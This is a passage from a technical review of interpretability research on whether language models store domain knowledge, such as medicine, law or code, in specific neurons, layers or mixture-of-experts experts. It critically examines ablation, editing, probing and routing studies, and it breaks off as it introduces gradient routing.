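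Han and colleagues also selected neurons that changed the answer, whereas Armstrong's team selected those most active while the model read the question. A neuron could be active on every subject and still affect the answers to only one. Nobody has applied Han and colleagues' method to the school subjects in the same models, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from this difference in method.

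Other work suggests that a domain need not match a single language. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) finds neurons in Llama-3.1-8B whose removal mainly damages predictions of text about one culture. About 76 per cent of the effect came from neurons that were not also language neurons. However, text about a culture contains its own names and places, so separate tokens might explain this as well. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) reports that ablations harmed medical performance, and *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that ablations in mixture-of-experts models harmed performance on matching tasks.

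### Neurons that predict false answers

If models used different neurons for different fields, the signs that a model is about to give a false answer might also differ between fields. In 2025 *H-Neurons* reported that fewer than 0.1 per cent of feed-forward neurons could predict whether a model would hallucinate, or confidently state something false. Two teams then tested whether such neurons also predict hallucinations outside the field in which researchers find them.

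Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested five models on six kinds of question: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgment and flaws in computer code. In each model, they multiplied every neuron's activation by the length of its output vector, then trained classifiers to predict wrong answers from only a few neurons. The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.783 on the domain they were trained on and 0.563 on the others. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

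They conclude that different fields involve different hallucination neurons. But the tasks differed in form as well as in subject. The financial task was to classify the sentiment of a sentence, and the code task was to decide whether a program had a security flaw. If a model wrongly answers "yes" more often than "no", a classifier can predict errors by detecting that the model is about to answer "yes". That classifier would then fail on tasks with other answers, or even predict the opposite of the truth. This may be why one classifier trained on code scored only 0.210 on moral questions. Transfer between law and science was better, at about 0.7 in both directions.

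Zeroing the selected neurons changed the rate of wrong answers by about 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. These neurons can be used to predict errors, but the experiment provides no evidence that they cause them.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) used three sets of open questions, on trivia, biomedicine and topics from web searches, that were more alike in form than the tasks in the other study. In Gemma 3 4B, classifiers trained on one set scored between 0.63 and 0.87 on the others. The classifier trained on trivia did best on biomedicine, so at least part of the signal was not specific to a field. This supports the suspicion that differences in task form caused much of the failure in the other study.

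Yet no neuron appeared in all three selections, and the biomedical and web-search selections had none in common. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 were strongly correlated with at least one neuron that the classifier had left out. When several neurons carry almost the same information, a classifier limited to a few neurons selects among them more or less arbitrarily, and a slightly different sample of questions can change the selection. Cavus and colleagues confirmed this by repeating the selection on resampled data, where the sets overlapped by only 0.45 to 0.69 on average. The classifier can therefore select completely different neurons for two fields even when the model handles both in much the same way.

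## Studies of medical knowledge

Medicine is the most studied professional field, and several public models have both a general version and one trained further on medical text. Researchers have mapped medical concepts to layers, edited medical facts, and switched off units that respond to medical text or prompts. These methods measure different things, so two of them can identify the same part of a model without showing that it stores the knowledge.

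### Four ways to map a concept to layers

In *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025) applied four methods to five models to look for the layers that handle patients' ages, symptoms, diseases, drugs and doses.

| Method | What the researchers did | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Activation maps | Measured how well activations for short sentences about patients group by category, such as medical specialty | The categories are readable from the layer |
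| Gradients | Calculated how strongly the error on the right answer depends on the layer's weights | Small changes to those weights would change the answer |
| Layer removal | Skipped the layer and had GPT-4o rate the damage to the response | The model needs the layer for that prompt |
| Activation patching | Copied the layer's output from one prompt into a run on another | The layer's output helps decide between two answers |

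In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, they place age in layers 0 to 5, symptoms in layers 0 to 9 and 15 to 40, diseases in layers 0 to 5 or 27 to 37, and drugs in layers 15 to 45. The results for doses were less conclusive. They infer that this model stores most medical knowledge in its first half. In GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen-32B, however, most analyses pointed to the second half.

Which layers appear on the map depends partly on the rule used to select them. For activation maps, the team marked the layers where the grouping improved fastest, not where it was best. In Llama, the grouping was best at layer 58 for diseases, layer 63 for symptoms and layer 78 for drugs sorted by specialty. Choosing the best layers would have put all three in the second half of the model. Even at those layers the grouping was weak, with scores between 0.16 and 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1.

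For the other three methods, the team marked layers that scored above the 75th percentile. About a quarter of the 80 layers will exceed that threshold even if they all have nearly the same score. This matters most for layer removal, because Llama was one of the two models least affected by it.

The patching scores for drug doses have a further problem. The formula is

$$P = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

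where each term is the difference between the scores of two possible answers. The result should normally lie between 0 and 1, but the best layer for doses scored 2.64 in Llama and 7.33 in Qwen, with a spread of 12.29. Such values can arise when the model hardly distinguishes the two prompts. If the clean run gives 0.1, the corrupted run 0 and the patched run 0.7, the score is 7, although nothing much has happened.

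Marinescu and colleagues suggest that the second half of Llama stores other kinds of knowledge, but they didn't compare medicine with any other field. Skipping an early layer might damage answers about law just as badly. One of the prompts they used to test layer removal, about how long people live around the world, has little to do with medicine.

### Edits in layers 4 to 8

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested how well editing methods such as ROME can change medical facts. In three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they edited layers 4 to 8, which they chose based on their own experiments. This seems to agree with the map of Llama, which also points to the first half of the model.

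The two studies agree only superficially. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so its layers 4 to 8 correspond roughly to layers 10 to 20 of an 80-layer model. Marinescu's team gives ranges for age and diseases that include none of those layers, and its ranges for symptoms and drugs overlap with them only from layer 15 upward. The studies conflict on Qwen, since the editing team used the same early layers in Qwen2.5-7B, while the map of Qwen-32B mostly marks layers in the second half.

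The experiments with causal tracing showed that the best layer to edit need not be the layer that stores the fact. The medical edits are even weaker evidence of where knowledge is stored, because the team edited only facts behind questions the model had answered wrongly. A successful edit added an answer the model had not given before, so it can't show where the model stored its existing medical knowledge.

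Most of the edits failed. The researchers tested each edited model on the original question, a new clinical scenario that required the same fact, and an unrelated question that the model had answered correctly before the edit. In Llama 3.1 8B, with facts from Indian medical entrance exams, ROME succeeded on 32.7 per cent of the original questions and 29.6 per cent of the new scenarios. After the edits, the model answered only 61.6 per cent of the unrelated questions correctly. AlphaEdit, a newer editing method, did better on all three, with 43.9, 31.2 and 86.7 per cent.

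ROME's success rate may overstate what the model learned. These exams have four options per question. If the edited model chose among them, an edit that only stopped it from giving its old wrong answer, so that it picked at random from the other three, would succeed a third of the time.

### Removing the neurons most active on medical text

*Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* tested neurons instead of whole layers. The team ran 100 million tokens of medical journal articles through general and medical versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, then ranked the neurons by their average activation. Zeroing the top 1 per cent of neurons lowered performance on medical tests by 20 per cent on average, and zeroing the top 5 per cent lowered it by 62.6 per cent. These falls are relative, so a model that originally answered 70 per cent of four-option questions correctly would score 56 per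 cent with the top 1 per cent zeroed and 26 per cent, about the level of guessing, with the top 5 per cent zeroed.

The team concludes that a small subset of neurons carries important medical information, but it describes no random control and no test outside medicine. It ranked neurons on medical text alone, so the top 1 per cent, about 4,600 neurons in Llama 3 8B, may include always-active neurons that every task needs. The ranking also used only the gate branch, which doesn't by itself determine a neuron's contribution.

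The fine-tuned models withstood the removal of the top 1 per cent better than the base models did. This was true of the general instruction-tuned versions as well as the medical ones, so medical training can't be the whole explanation. Part of it may be that tuned models follow the required answer format more reliably. When the team subtracted all the weight changes made by fine-tuning from the medical version of Llama 3, which restores the base model, the share of answers in a valid format fell from 99.6 to 54.7 per cent. A model that barely keeps to the format may lose it after less damage than a tuned model would.

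### What medical training changes

In each layer, roughly the same share of neurons was active on medical text in all versions of a model. The team had expected more neurons to be active after medical training, as should happen if the training created many new medical neurons.

Different neurons might still be active in the two versions. To check, the researchers wrote each layer as a string of ones and zeros, with a one for every active neuron, and counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one version's string into the other's. The distances were small, but this measure can understate the difference. For example, the strings 1010 and 0101 differ for all four neurons, but their distance is only 2, because deleting the first digit of 1010 and adding a 1 at the end gives 0101. Since neurons have no meaningful order, counting the neurons that differ would be a better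 measure.

Other evidence also suggests that fine-tuning changes little. The weights of the base and tuned models were very similar. In the layer maps, Gemma 3 27B and its medical version, MedGemma, had their best grouping at almost the same layers: layer 12 for symptoms, layer 61 for diseases, and layers 44 and 45 for drugs. But the grouping was very poor in both models, so this match is weaker evidence than it seems.

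To find which weights changed in new directions, the team also subtracted the base weights from the tuned ones and measured how much of the change lay along directions the original matrix already used, with 1 meaning all of it. In the two medical models, the score was about 0.98 for the down projection and between 0.20 and 0.28 for the gate and up projections. The team infers that training adds new knowledge mainly through the gate and up projections, which determine when a neuron activates.

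The shapes of the matrices may explain much of this difference. In Llama 3 8B, the team's measure treats each column of the gate matrix as a direction in a space of 14,336 dimensions. The matrix has only 4,096 columns, so they can cover at most 4,096 of those dimensions, and most of a random change would fall outside them. The down projection has the opposite shape, and its columns can cover all 4,096 dimensions of their space, so nearly any change would seem to follow existing directions. Only a comparison with random changes could show whether medical training affects these matrices differently.

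### The same damage for every kind of doctor

Liang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation*, asked whether a model uses different units when a prompt tells it to answer as a medical student, a resident or an experienced doctor. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, not feed-forward neurons. For each role, they took the four layers that the prompt changed most and set to zero the 5 per cent of coordinates in each layer with the largest changes.

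In Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy on MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions, fell by 5.1 percentage points for the resident, 6.0 for the student and 4.6 for a Chinese doctor. Removing the coordinates chosen for one role harmed the others about equally. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in much the same way in every role. This is plausible, since the role prompts had changed accuracy by less than 2 per cent.

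But the selection method could have produced the same result even if the roles differed inside the model. It ranks coordinates by absolute change, which favours those with very large values. The same few coordinates could therefore be among those chosen for every role, and removing them would harm performance in every role.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The paper plots a random control but doesn't give its figures in the text. One table lists a fall of 46 points on MedQA for the same number of layers and percentage of coordinates, but doesn't name the model. Since every question was medical, the experiment can't show whether these coordinates matter more for medicine than for anything else.

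### Neurons needed for one medical exam

Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, changed the neurons' output weights instead of their activations. They replaced the size of every entry in a neuron's output vector $w$ with the average size, and kept the signs:

$$\hat w = \text{sign}(w)\cdot \text{mean}(|w|)$$

For example, (4, −1, 0.5, −0.5) becomes (1.5, −1.5, 1.5, −1.5). The neuron still pushes each coordinate in the same direction, and the sizes still add up to 6, but they are now all equal. The team calls this crushing the neuron. It then measured how much this reduced the margin, which is the score of the right option minus the score of the highest-scoring wrong option.

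This ablation is closer to a test of storage than the others, because it concerns the weights themselves. It still can't distinguish a neuron that stores a medical fact from one that helps the model format the answer correctly, since both may have finely tuned output weights.

The researchers searched for such neurons in four base models and six medical ones, using questions from MedQA. They kept a neuron as an "anchor" if crushing it lowered the margin on separate questions by at least two standard deviations more than crushing an average random neuron did. Each medical model had 38 to 66 anchors, and each base model had 9 to 31. They estimated that chance could account for up to 18 to 27 per cent of the anchors in the medical models. In the base models, the anchors' effect on new MedQA questions was barely larger than that of random neurons, so the lower counts are weak evidence of how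 much medical training added.

They then replaced the activations of all the anchors in each medical model with their averages. The table shows the resulting change in accuracy, in percentage points, on MedQA and two other medical tests. MedMCQA's questions come from Indian entrance exams, and PubMedQA's are about biomedical research.

| Model | MedQA accuracy before | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
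|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma (4B) | 62.1% | −14.2 | +1.3 | −0.4 |
| BioMed-L3 | 73.3% | −12.5 | −3.7 | −3.3 |
| AlphaMed-8B | 71.3% | −28.4 | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| Meditron | 60.4% | −13.3 | −1.7 | −1.2 |
| AlphaMed-7B | 69.6% | −12.1 | −5.0 | −0.4 |
| AFM-OpenMed | 50.8% | −6.2 | +1.6 | −0.4 |

The ablation had no control in which randomly chosen neurons were removed. The other two tests partly make up for this, because removing neurons that every task needs would have lowered all three scores. But they also show that the models don't need these neurons for medicine in general. AlphaMed-8B lost 28 points on MedQA but none on MedMCQA, which is also a medical test with four-option questions. The anchors may help with something particular to MedQA, such as its descriptions of patients, or with answers memorised from similar questions during training.

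The neurons have some effect on other medical questions. Crushing them one at a time lowered the average margin on MedMCQA in all six medical models. In MedGemma, the margin fell by an average of 0.096 per neuron on MedMCQA and 0.034 on MedQA. These changes were evidently too small to alter many answers.

On PubMedQA, crushing the anchors raised the average margin in MedGemma and BioMed-L3, the two models whose medical training consisted only of imitating example answers. The anchors that raised the margin when crushed were on average 2.9 and 2.0 layers deeper than the other anchors in the same model. The four models whose training included other methods, mostly reinforcement learning (rewarding correct answers), showed no significant difference in depth. The training method may not explain this contrast, because Shreyas and colleagues found a similar link with depth in three further models,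 and it was strongest in one trained with reinforcement learning. Removing all the anchors didn't improve accuracy on PubMedQA in either MedGemma or BioMed-L3.

### How to test for medical neurons

To find neurons specific to medicine, researchers could take exam questions in the same format from medicine and several other fields, such as law and engineering. They would select the neurons that contribute more to medical answers than to answers in any other field, leaving out those that are highly active in every field. They would then remove the selected neurons and test the model on new questions.

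Removing the neurons selected for medicine should lower accuracy on several kinds of medical test and hardly change it in other fields. Removing random neurons with similar activity from the same layers should do much less harm. Researchers would also need to select neurons for law in the same way and show that removing them damages law but not medicine. Otherwise, medical questions might just be harder, so that a model with any kind of damage would get them wrong first.

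The three ablation studies did only some of this.

| Part of the experiment | *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* | Liang and colleagues | Shreyas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected units by comparing medicine with other fields | No | No | No |
| Removed random units as a control | None described | Yes, but without figures in the text | Only when measuring margins |
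| Used several medical tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tested other fields | None described | No | No |

The school-subject experiment by Armstrong's team came closer because it compared biomedicine with other subjects and used a random control, but the separation was weak and uneven.

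## Neurons and experts in mixture-of-experts models

In most of the models described so far, every token passes through all the neurons in each feed-forward layer. A mixture-of-experts model divides the layer into separate blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. If one expert handled medicine and another law, researchers could locate a field's knowledge by seeing which experts process its tokens. They disagree about whether experts specialise in this way, partly because the choice of active neurons inside the experts differs more clearly between domains than the choice of experts does.

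### How a router chooses experts

Each expert is a small feed-forward layer with its own neurons. A matrix $W_r$, called the router, gives every expert a score, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. For a token $t$ with vector $x_t$,

$$h = W_r x_t, \qquad p_e(t) = \frac{\exp(h_e)}{\sum_j \exp(h_j)}, \qquad y_t = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{top } k} p_e(t)\,\text{FFN}_e(x_t)$$

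The model computes only the $k$ experts with the largest weights. Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, which give weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With $k = 2$, the layer's output is 0.64 times the first expert's output plus 0.24 times the second's. Some models rescale the two weights to add up to one, which makes them 0.73 and 0.27.

Each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts of 768 neurons and uses eight experts per token. At least 93.75 per cent of a layer's 98,304 neurons therefore contribute exactly nothing to a given token.

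Developers train the router along with the rest of the model, normally without labelling texts by subject, although some training methods do assign parts of a model by data label. Without a correction, the router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, so developers usually add a training penalty for uneven use, a technique called load balancing.

### Why people expected subject specialists

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) explains why people expect experts to specialise by subject. Mixture-of-experts models perform well while using only 2 to 15 per cent of their parameters on each input. An obvious explanation is that each token goes to experts that have learned from similar material, so that medical text goes to a medical expert and stories to another.

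A layer usually has between 8 and 128 experts, far fewer than the number of narrow topics in text, so each expert must handle many topics. These could be related, such as anatomy, diseases and surgery, or unrelated. Lasy and colleagues expect them to be unrelated, because topics that rarely occur together interfere less when they share an expert. The same reasoning explains why rare features share neurons.

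Their other argument is about load balancing, which pushes the model to use all its experts evenly. A passage is usually about one subject. If a training batch contained only a few subjects, the model could balance the load only by spreading each subject over many experts. This argument is less convincing for OLMoE, one of the two models they studied, because its batches of four million tokens can hold thousands of documents. It would apply to OLMoE only if the developers balanced the load over much smaller pieces of each batch.

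### Tokens, subjects or narrow tasks

*Mixtral of Experts* (2024) examines whether the experts in Mixtral, which has eight per layer, specialise in fields such as mathematics, biology and philosophy. It reports no obvious pattern. In the first, middle and last layers, the router distributed biology abstracts, philosophy papers and scientific papers written in LaTeX (a typesetting language) over the experts in almost the same way. Only a set of mathematics problems differed slightly. Syntax did seem to matter, because the tokens that indent computer code always went to the same experts. Lasy and colleagues repeated the comparison on a newer model and again found little difference between subjects.

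Evidence about single tokens supports the same view. *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (2024) reports that the developers of OpenMoE and OLMoE found their models often send the same token to the same expert whatever the context. However, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, cite the OLMoE report as evidence that experts specialise by subject, so OLMoE has been used to support both sides of the dispute.

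Other work from 2026 is also divided, and *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* describes two examples. *What Gets Activated*, by Hu, Li and colleagues, reports domain-specific routing patterns, while *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, by Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, links routing to the geometry of the vectors that reach the router.

Herbst and colleagues argue that most experts perform narrow tasks. They collected the passages on which each expert changed the residual stream most and asked a language model to describe the expert's role in one sentence. They then tested whether a language model could use the description to recognise new examples, and the F1 score was above 0.8 for most experts. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, and another completes chemical names. A few experts resemble subject specialists, including one in OLMoE that works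 mostly on patents and legal documents.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because half of the test examples were positive and a model that always answered "yes" would score 0.67. Lasy and colleagues tested descriptions made by the same method on a sample in which only 15 per cent of the examples were positive, where always answering "yes" scores 0.26. The descriptions scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. Herbst's team also drew its test examples from each expert's strongest activations, so its descriptions may fit those activations but miss much of what the expert does otherwise.

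Herbst and colleagues also measured how far the words each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In the later layers of OLMoE, the difference was much larger when they sorted words into 5,000 categories than when they used 10. They regard this as strong evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks. But such measures tend to rise whenever categories get finer, so the increase alone doesn't rule out that experts specialise in broad subjects.

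Lasy and colleagues used features from sparse autoencoders instead. They grouped all features by meaning into about 50 clusters and, for each expert, counted how many clusters contained the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would choose it. They expected a subject specialist's features to fall into a single cluster, while 20 random features would fall into about 16.6. The average was 11.3 clusters per expert in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE.

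Requiring an expert's features to fall in one cluster is too strict a test of specialisation, because an expert for medicine could have features in separate clusters for drugs, anatomy and hospital records. But some experts combine features that don't fit any one subject. One responded both to a type of instruction in the programming language C and to herbs and spices.

### Neurons inside the experts

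An expert with many roles may still contain specialised neurons. Herbst and colleagues applied the sparse probes described earlier to 12 models and 58 features, such as parts of speech and programming languages. Single neurons in experts matched these features better than those in ordinary feed-forward layers. The advantage was greater in models that use a smaller share of their experts for each token.

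The comparison favoured the experts, however. The team tested each probe only on tokens that the router had sent to that expert, then kept the best expert in the model. If 95 per cent of the tokens reaching an expert are code, a probe that always answers "code" has an F1 of 0.97. Unless the team rebalanced the examples after this step, some of the experts' advantage may come from the router.

In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues asked whether different kinds of text depend on different neurons. They studied four Qwen models, GLM-4.7-Flash and OLMoE, using texts from chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. All but code appeared in two formats, free-form text and multiple-choice questions, which made nine groups. The team used half of each group's 128 documents to find neurons and the other half to check the results.

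They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output. For neuron $i$ in expert $e$, with activation $s_{e,i}(t)$ on token $t$ and output vector $d_{e,i}$, the score over a body of text is

$$I_{e,i} = \lVert d_{e,i} \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t \big(p_e(t)\,s_{e,i}(t)\big)^2}$$

where $p_e(t)$ is zero if the router doesn't choose the expert. Suppose a neuron's output vector has length 0.4. On one token its activation is 6 and its expert's weight is 0.5, and on another its activation is −20 and the weight is 0.2. A third token goes to other experts. The weighted activations are 3, −4 and 0, so the score is $0.4 \times \sqrt{9 + 16} = 2$.

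The score includes the output weights, so it would rank neuron A above neuron B in the three-neuron example from the first section. It doesn't show whether a contribution makes the right answer more or less likely.

For each group, the team took the 6.25 per cent of neurons with the highest scores in each layer. The table shows how many of these neurons two sets shared, averaged over layers.

| Model | Two samples of the same group | Two different groups |
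|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.1% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66.2% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.4% | 19.3% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 69.7% | 18.7% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 57.8% | 15.2% |
| OLMoE | 74.3% | 23.7% |

In Qwen3, each set has 6,144 neurons per layer. Sets from two samples of the same group share about 4,060 neurons, and sets from two different groups share about 1,000. Two random sets would share 384, or about 6 per cent. The gap was just as clear when the team selected 1 per cent or 12.5 per cent of the neurons.

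### More than routing and vocabulary

The router alone might cause these differences. If it sends medical text and code to different experts, the highest-scoring neurons for each type of text will differ even if no expert contains specialised neurons.

To test this, Zhou and colleagues calculated how much overlap routing alone would produce. Suppose an expert supplies ten neurons to the medical set and six to the code set. If only routing mattered, the expert's neurons would rank in the same order for both, so the medical set would include all six code neurons. Adding up the shared neurons over all experts gives an expected overlap of 28.9 per cent between different groups in Qwen3. The actual overlap was 16.3 per cent, so different groups use partly different neurons within the same experts. Random variation between documents explains some of the gap, since two samples of the same group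 share only 66 per cent.

Vocabulary could be another cause, because medical text and code contain different words. The team therefore repeated the comparison using only tokens that occur in every group. Only 6 to 11 tokens qualified, presumably mostly punctuation and digits, since they also had to appear in Chinese text.

On these tokens, the overlap between different groups rose (from 23.7 to 48.2 per cent in OLMoE), which supports the idea that the token itself affects which experts and neurons matter. But the overlap within a group also rose, and 74 to 91 per cent of the original gap between the two remained. The model relies on different neurons for the same token in different kinds of text, probably because attention has already added information about the surrounding text.

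### The effect of task format

The free-form and multiple-choice groups for a given domain shared only about 35 per cent of their neurons on average, compared with 61 per cent for two samples of free-form text and 67 per cent for two samples of multiple-choice questions. A set of "medical neurons" found with exam questions may therefore differ considerably from one found with conversations between patients and doctors. This fits the earlier finding that removing one medical model's neurons for MedQA did not affect its accuracy on another medical exam.

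The two formats came from different datasets, so they also differed in content and style. The multiple-choice mathematics group, for example, included science questions. Format may therefore account for less of the difference than it appears to.

The domain still mattered when the format stayed the same. Among the multiple-choice groups in Qwen3, two samples from the same group shared 68.8 per cent of their neurons, while samples from different groups shared 18.1 per cent. In five of the six models, the two medical groups shared more neurons than any other pair.

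The texts used for scoring also affect which neurons can apparently be removed without much harm. Removing the lower-scoring half of Qwen3's neurons cut its score on a programming test from 88 to 4 per cent when the neurons were scored on all nine groups plus finance and law. When they were scored on only the five free-form groups, removing half left the model with a score of 66.8 per cent. The format of the texts may explain the difference, but so may the larger share of code, which was one of five groups in the second ranking and one of eleven in the first.

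### How a mixed expert can attract one domain

Zhou and colleagues next asked whether a domain's neurons are concentrated in particular experts. They kept only the exclusive neurons, meaning those in the top 6.25 per cent for exactly one of the nine groups. These made up 28 to 40 per cent of each set. They then calculated an expert's enrichment for a domain:

$$F_{d,e} = \frac{n_{d,e}/n_e}{n_d/n}$$

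Here $n_{d,e}$ is the number of exclusive neurons for domain $d$ in expert $e$, and $n_e$ is the total number of exclusive neurons in that expert across all domains. The corresponding counts for the whole layer are $n_d$ and $n$. Suppose a layer has 1,000 exclusive neurons, of which 100 (10 per cent) are medical.

| Expert | Exclusive neurons | Medical ones | Enrichment for medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
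| A | 20 | 8 | 0.4 / 0.1 = 4 |
| B | 200 | 20 | 0.1 / 0.1 = 1 |
| C | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Expert B has more medical neurons than expert A, but only because it has more exclusive neurons of every kind. Most of expert A's exclusive neurons belong to domains other than medicine. If six of them are for code, and code also accounts for 10 per cent of the layer's exclusive neurons, expert A has an enrichment of 3 for code as well.

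In the six models, 13 to 23 per cent of experts were enriched for a given group more than chance would explain. These experts contained 66 to 83 per cent of the group's exclusive neurons and also received more of its tokens in held-out documents. In Qwen3, the enriched experts received 40 per cent of all expert assignments for their own group and 14 per cent for the other groups. The two figures were much closer in Qwen1.5, at 27 and 23 per cent.

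An expert can therefore receive a disproportionate share of medical text even though most of the tokens it processes come from other subjects. Suppose medicine and code each make up 10 per cent of a corpus, and expert A receives 20 per cent of the medical tokens, 15 per cent of the code and 5 per cent of everything else. Medical tokens are four times as likely as most other tokens to reach it, but they make up about 27 per cent of the tokens it processes. A researcher who tracked where medical text goes would see a preference, even though a sample of the expert's tokens would contain a mixture of subjects.

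This doesn't explain the Mixtral result, because its developers measured where each subject's tokens go and still found hardly any difference between subjects. With only eight experts per layer, each one may handle so many topics that differences in how often it receives each topic cancel out. The two studies also used different texts. Mixtral's developers compared English documents on different subjects, while Zhou's groups also differed in format and language.

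Part of the link between neuron enrichment and routing preference comes from how enrichment is scored. A neuron contributes only when the router chooses its expert, so an expert that receives more medical tokens will tend to have higher-scoring medical neurons. Across experts, the median correlation between enrichment and routing preference was between 0.37 and 0.67, depending on the model. Correcting each score for the number of tokens the expert had received reduced the correlations to between 0.16 and 0.38.

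### Removing a domain's neurons

To test whether the models need these neurons, the researchers zeroed the weights of the top 10 per cent in every layer for one group at a time. The table shows Qwen3.5's accuracy in per cent. The random figures are calculated from the differences the researchers report.

| Test | Intact | Random 10% removed | Top free-form neurons removed | Top multiple-choice neurons removed |
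|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 98.2 | 93.3 | 0.0 | – |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 97.1 | 96.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 84.4 | 82.8 | 76.8 | 37.4 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 65.4 | 60.2 | 52.8 | 52.2 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 82.6 | 80.8 | 77.0 | 69.5 |

Each row uses the neurons for the domain being tested, and HellaSwag is paired with the chat groups. Removing the code neurons reduced scores on both programming tests to 0.4 per cent or less in all six models. The Chinese exams are multiple-choice, and Qwen3.5's scores on them depended far more on the neurons found with multiple-choice questions than on those found with free-form Chinese.

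The medical result is less clear. The intact model scored only about ten points above the 55.2 per cent it would have got by answering "yes" to every question in PubMedQA. In Qwen1.5, removing the neurons for medical multiple-choice questions raised accuracy from 14.6 to 46.4 per cent. This does not necessarily mean that its medical knowledge improved, because the intact Qwen1.5 had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions, while the ablated version mostly answered "yes" or "no", which was more often right.

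The team tested each altered model only on the domain whose neurons they had removed, so the results show that the models need these neurons for that domain, but not that they need them less for other domains. The removed sets also included neurons shared between domains, and a random control can't show whether every task needs them.

Removing the free-form chat neurons from Qwen3.5 lowered its HellaSwag score by only 5.6 points, which is some evidence against general damage. The top 10 per cent of neurons for a group therefore doesn't always include neurons that every task needs. But HellaSwag only requires the model to choose between endings, while a program or a worked solution requires many correct tokens in a row, so general damage would harm programming and mathematics most. Removing the code neurons and testing the model on medicine and Chinese would help show whether the damage is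 general.

### Changes during training

Zhou and colleagues also tracked the neurons during OLMoE's training, using the same texts at 34 stages between 20 billion and about 5 trillion training tokens. At the first stage, two samples from the same group already shared 70.5 per cent of their top neurons, compared with 20.8 per cent for samples from different groups. The gap stayed between 48 and 50 percentage points for the rest of pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text.

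However, the importance of individual neurons changed a great deal. The correlation between their rankings by score at the first and last stages was only 0.34. A neuron that was important for medicine early in training was often much less important later, although the model as a whole remained just as specialised.

The ranking of neurons had a median correlation of 0.94 between consecutive recorded stages, compared with 0.99 for the ranking of experts by their neurons' total score. Totals are usually more stable than their parts, because increases in some neurons offset decreases in others. But neuron rankings could also change while routing stayed almost the same. In OLMoE, the team found 240 cases in which at most 5 per cent of the routing load moved between experts from one stage to the next but the neuron rankings had a correlation below 0.90. Of these, 209 met both conditions again on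 new documents.

Later training changed the rankings much less. The largest change came from the first step, which trained the finished base model on example answers. The median correlation between rankings before and after this step was 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella, another mixture-of-experts model. For the steps that followed, it was about 0.998 or higher. This agrees with the small differences between general and medical versions of ordinary models, although none of this later training was specifically medical.

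### Comparison with the school subjects

These results need not contradict the earlier experiment on school subjects, which found no neuron for which more than 60 per cent of activity came from one subject, because overlap between top-ranked sets is a weaker test of specialisation. Suppose the cutoff for the top 6.25 per cent is a score of 1, and a neuron scores 1.05 on medicine and 0.95 on each of three other domains. It counts as exclusive to medicine, although medicine accounts for only 27 per cent of its total. Small differences like this across thousands of neurons could keep the sets largely separate even if no neuron passed the 60 per cent threshold.

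Zhou and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which counts only neurons whose top group scored at least twice as high as the next. Between 10 and 24 per cent of neurons met it, depending on the model, and 75 to 85 per cent of those had the same top group on new documents. Many of these neurons may respond to Chinese or code, which also had clearly separate neurons in the earlier experiment. A neuron can easily meet this measure if the router sends its expert hardly any tokens from the other groups, whereas in an ordinary model every neuron processes every token.

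The texts differed too. The school questions were all in English and shared much of their vocabulary, whereas Zhou's groups differed in language, format and source as well as subject. Researchers could test whether experts make subject neurons more distinct by running the school questions through a mixture-of-experts model and an ordinary model trained on the same text, then applying both measures to each model.

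## Training a model to keep a domain in chosen neurons

A domain's knowledge is hard to find in a trained model because nobody knows where it is stored. Some researchers therefore reserve a group of neurons for a domain before training starts, then steer what the model learns from that domain's text into those neurons. If removing the neurons after training also removes the knowledge, the researchers know where the model stored it.

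Most of this work aims to let a developer offer certain knowledge only to trusted users. Knowledge of virology, for example, can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. Developers usually keep such knowledge out of a model by data filtering, or leaving the relevant text out of the training data. But filtering requires a separate training run for each version of the model, and it misses relevant text that nobody has labelled.

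### Gradient routing

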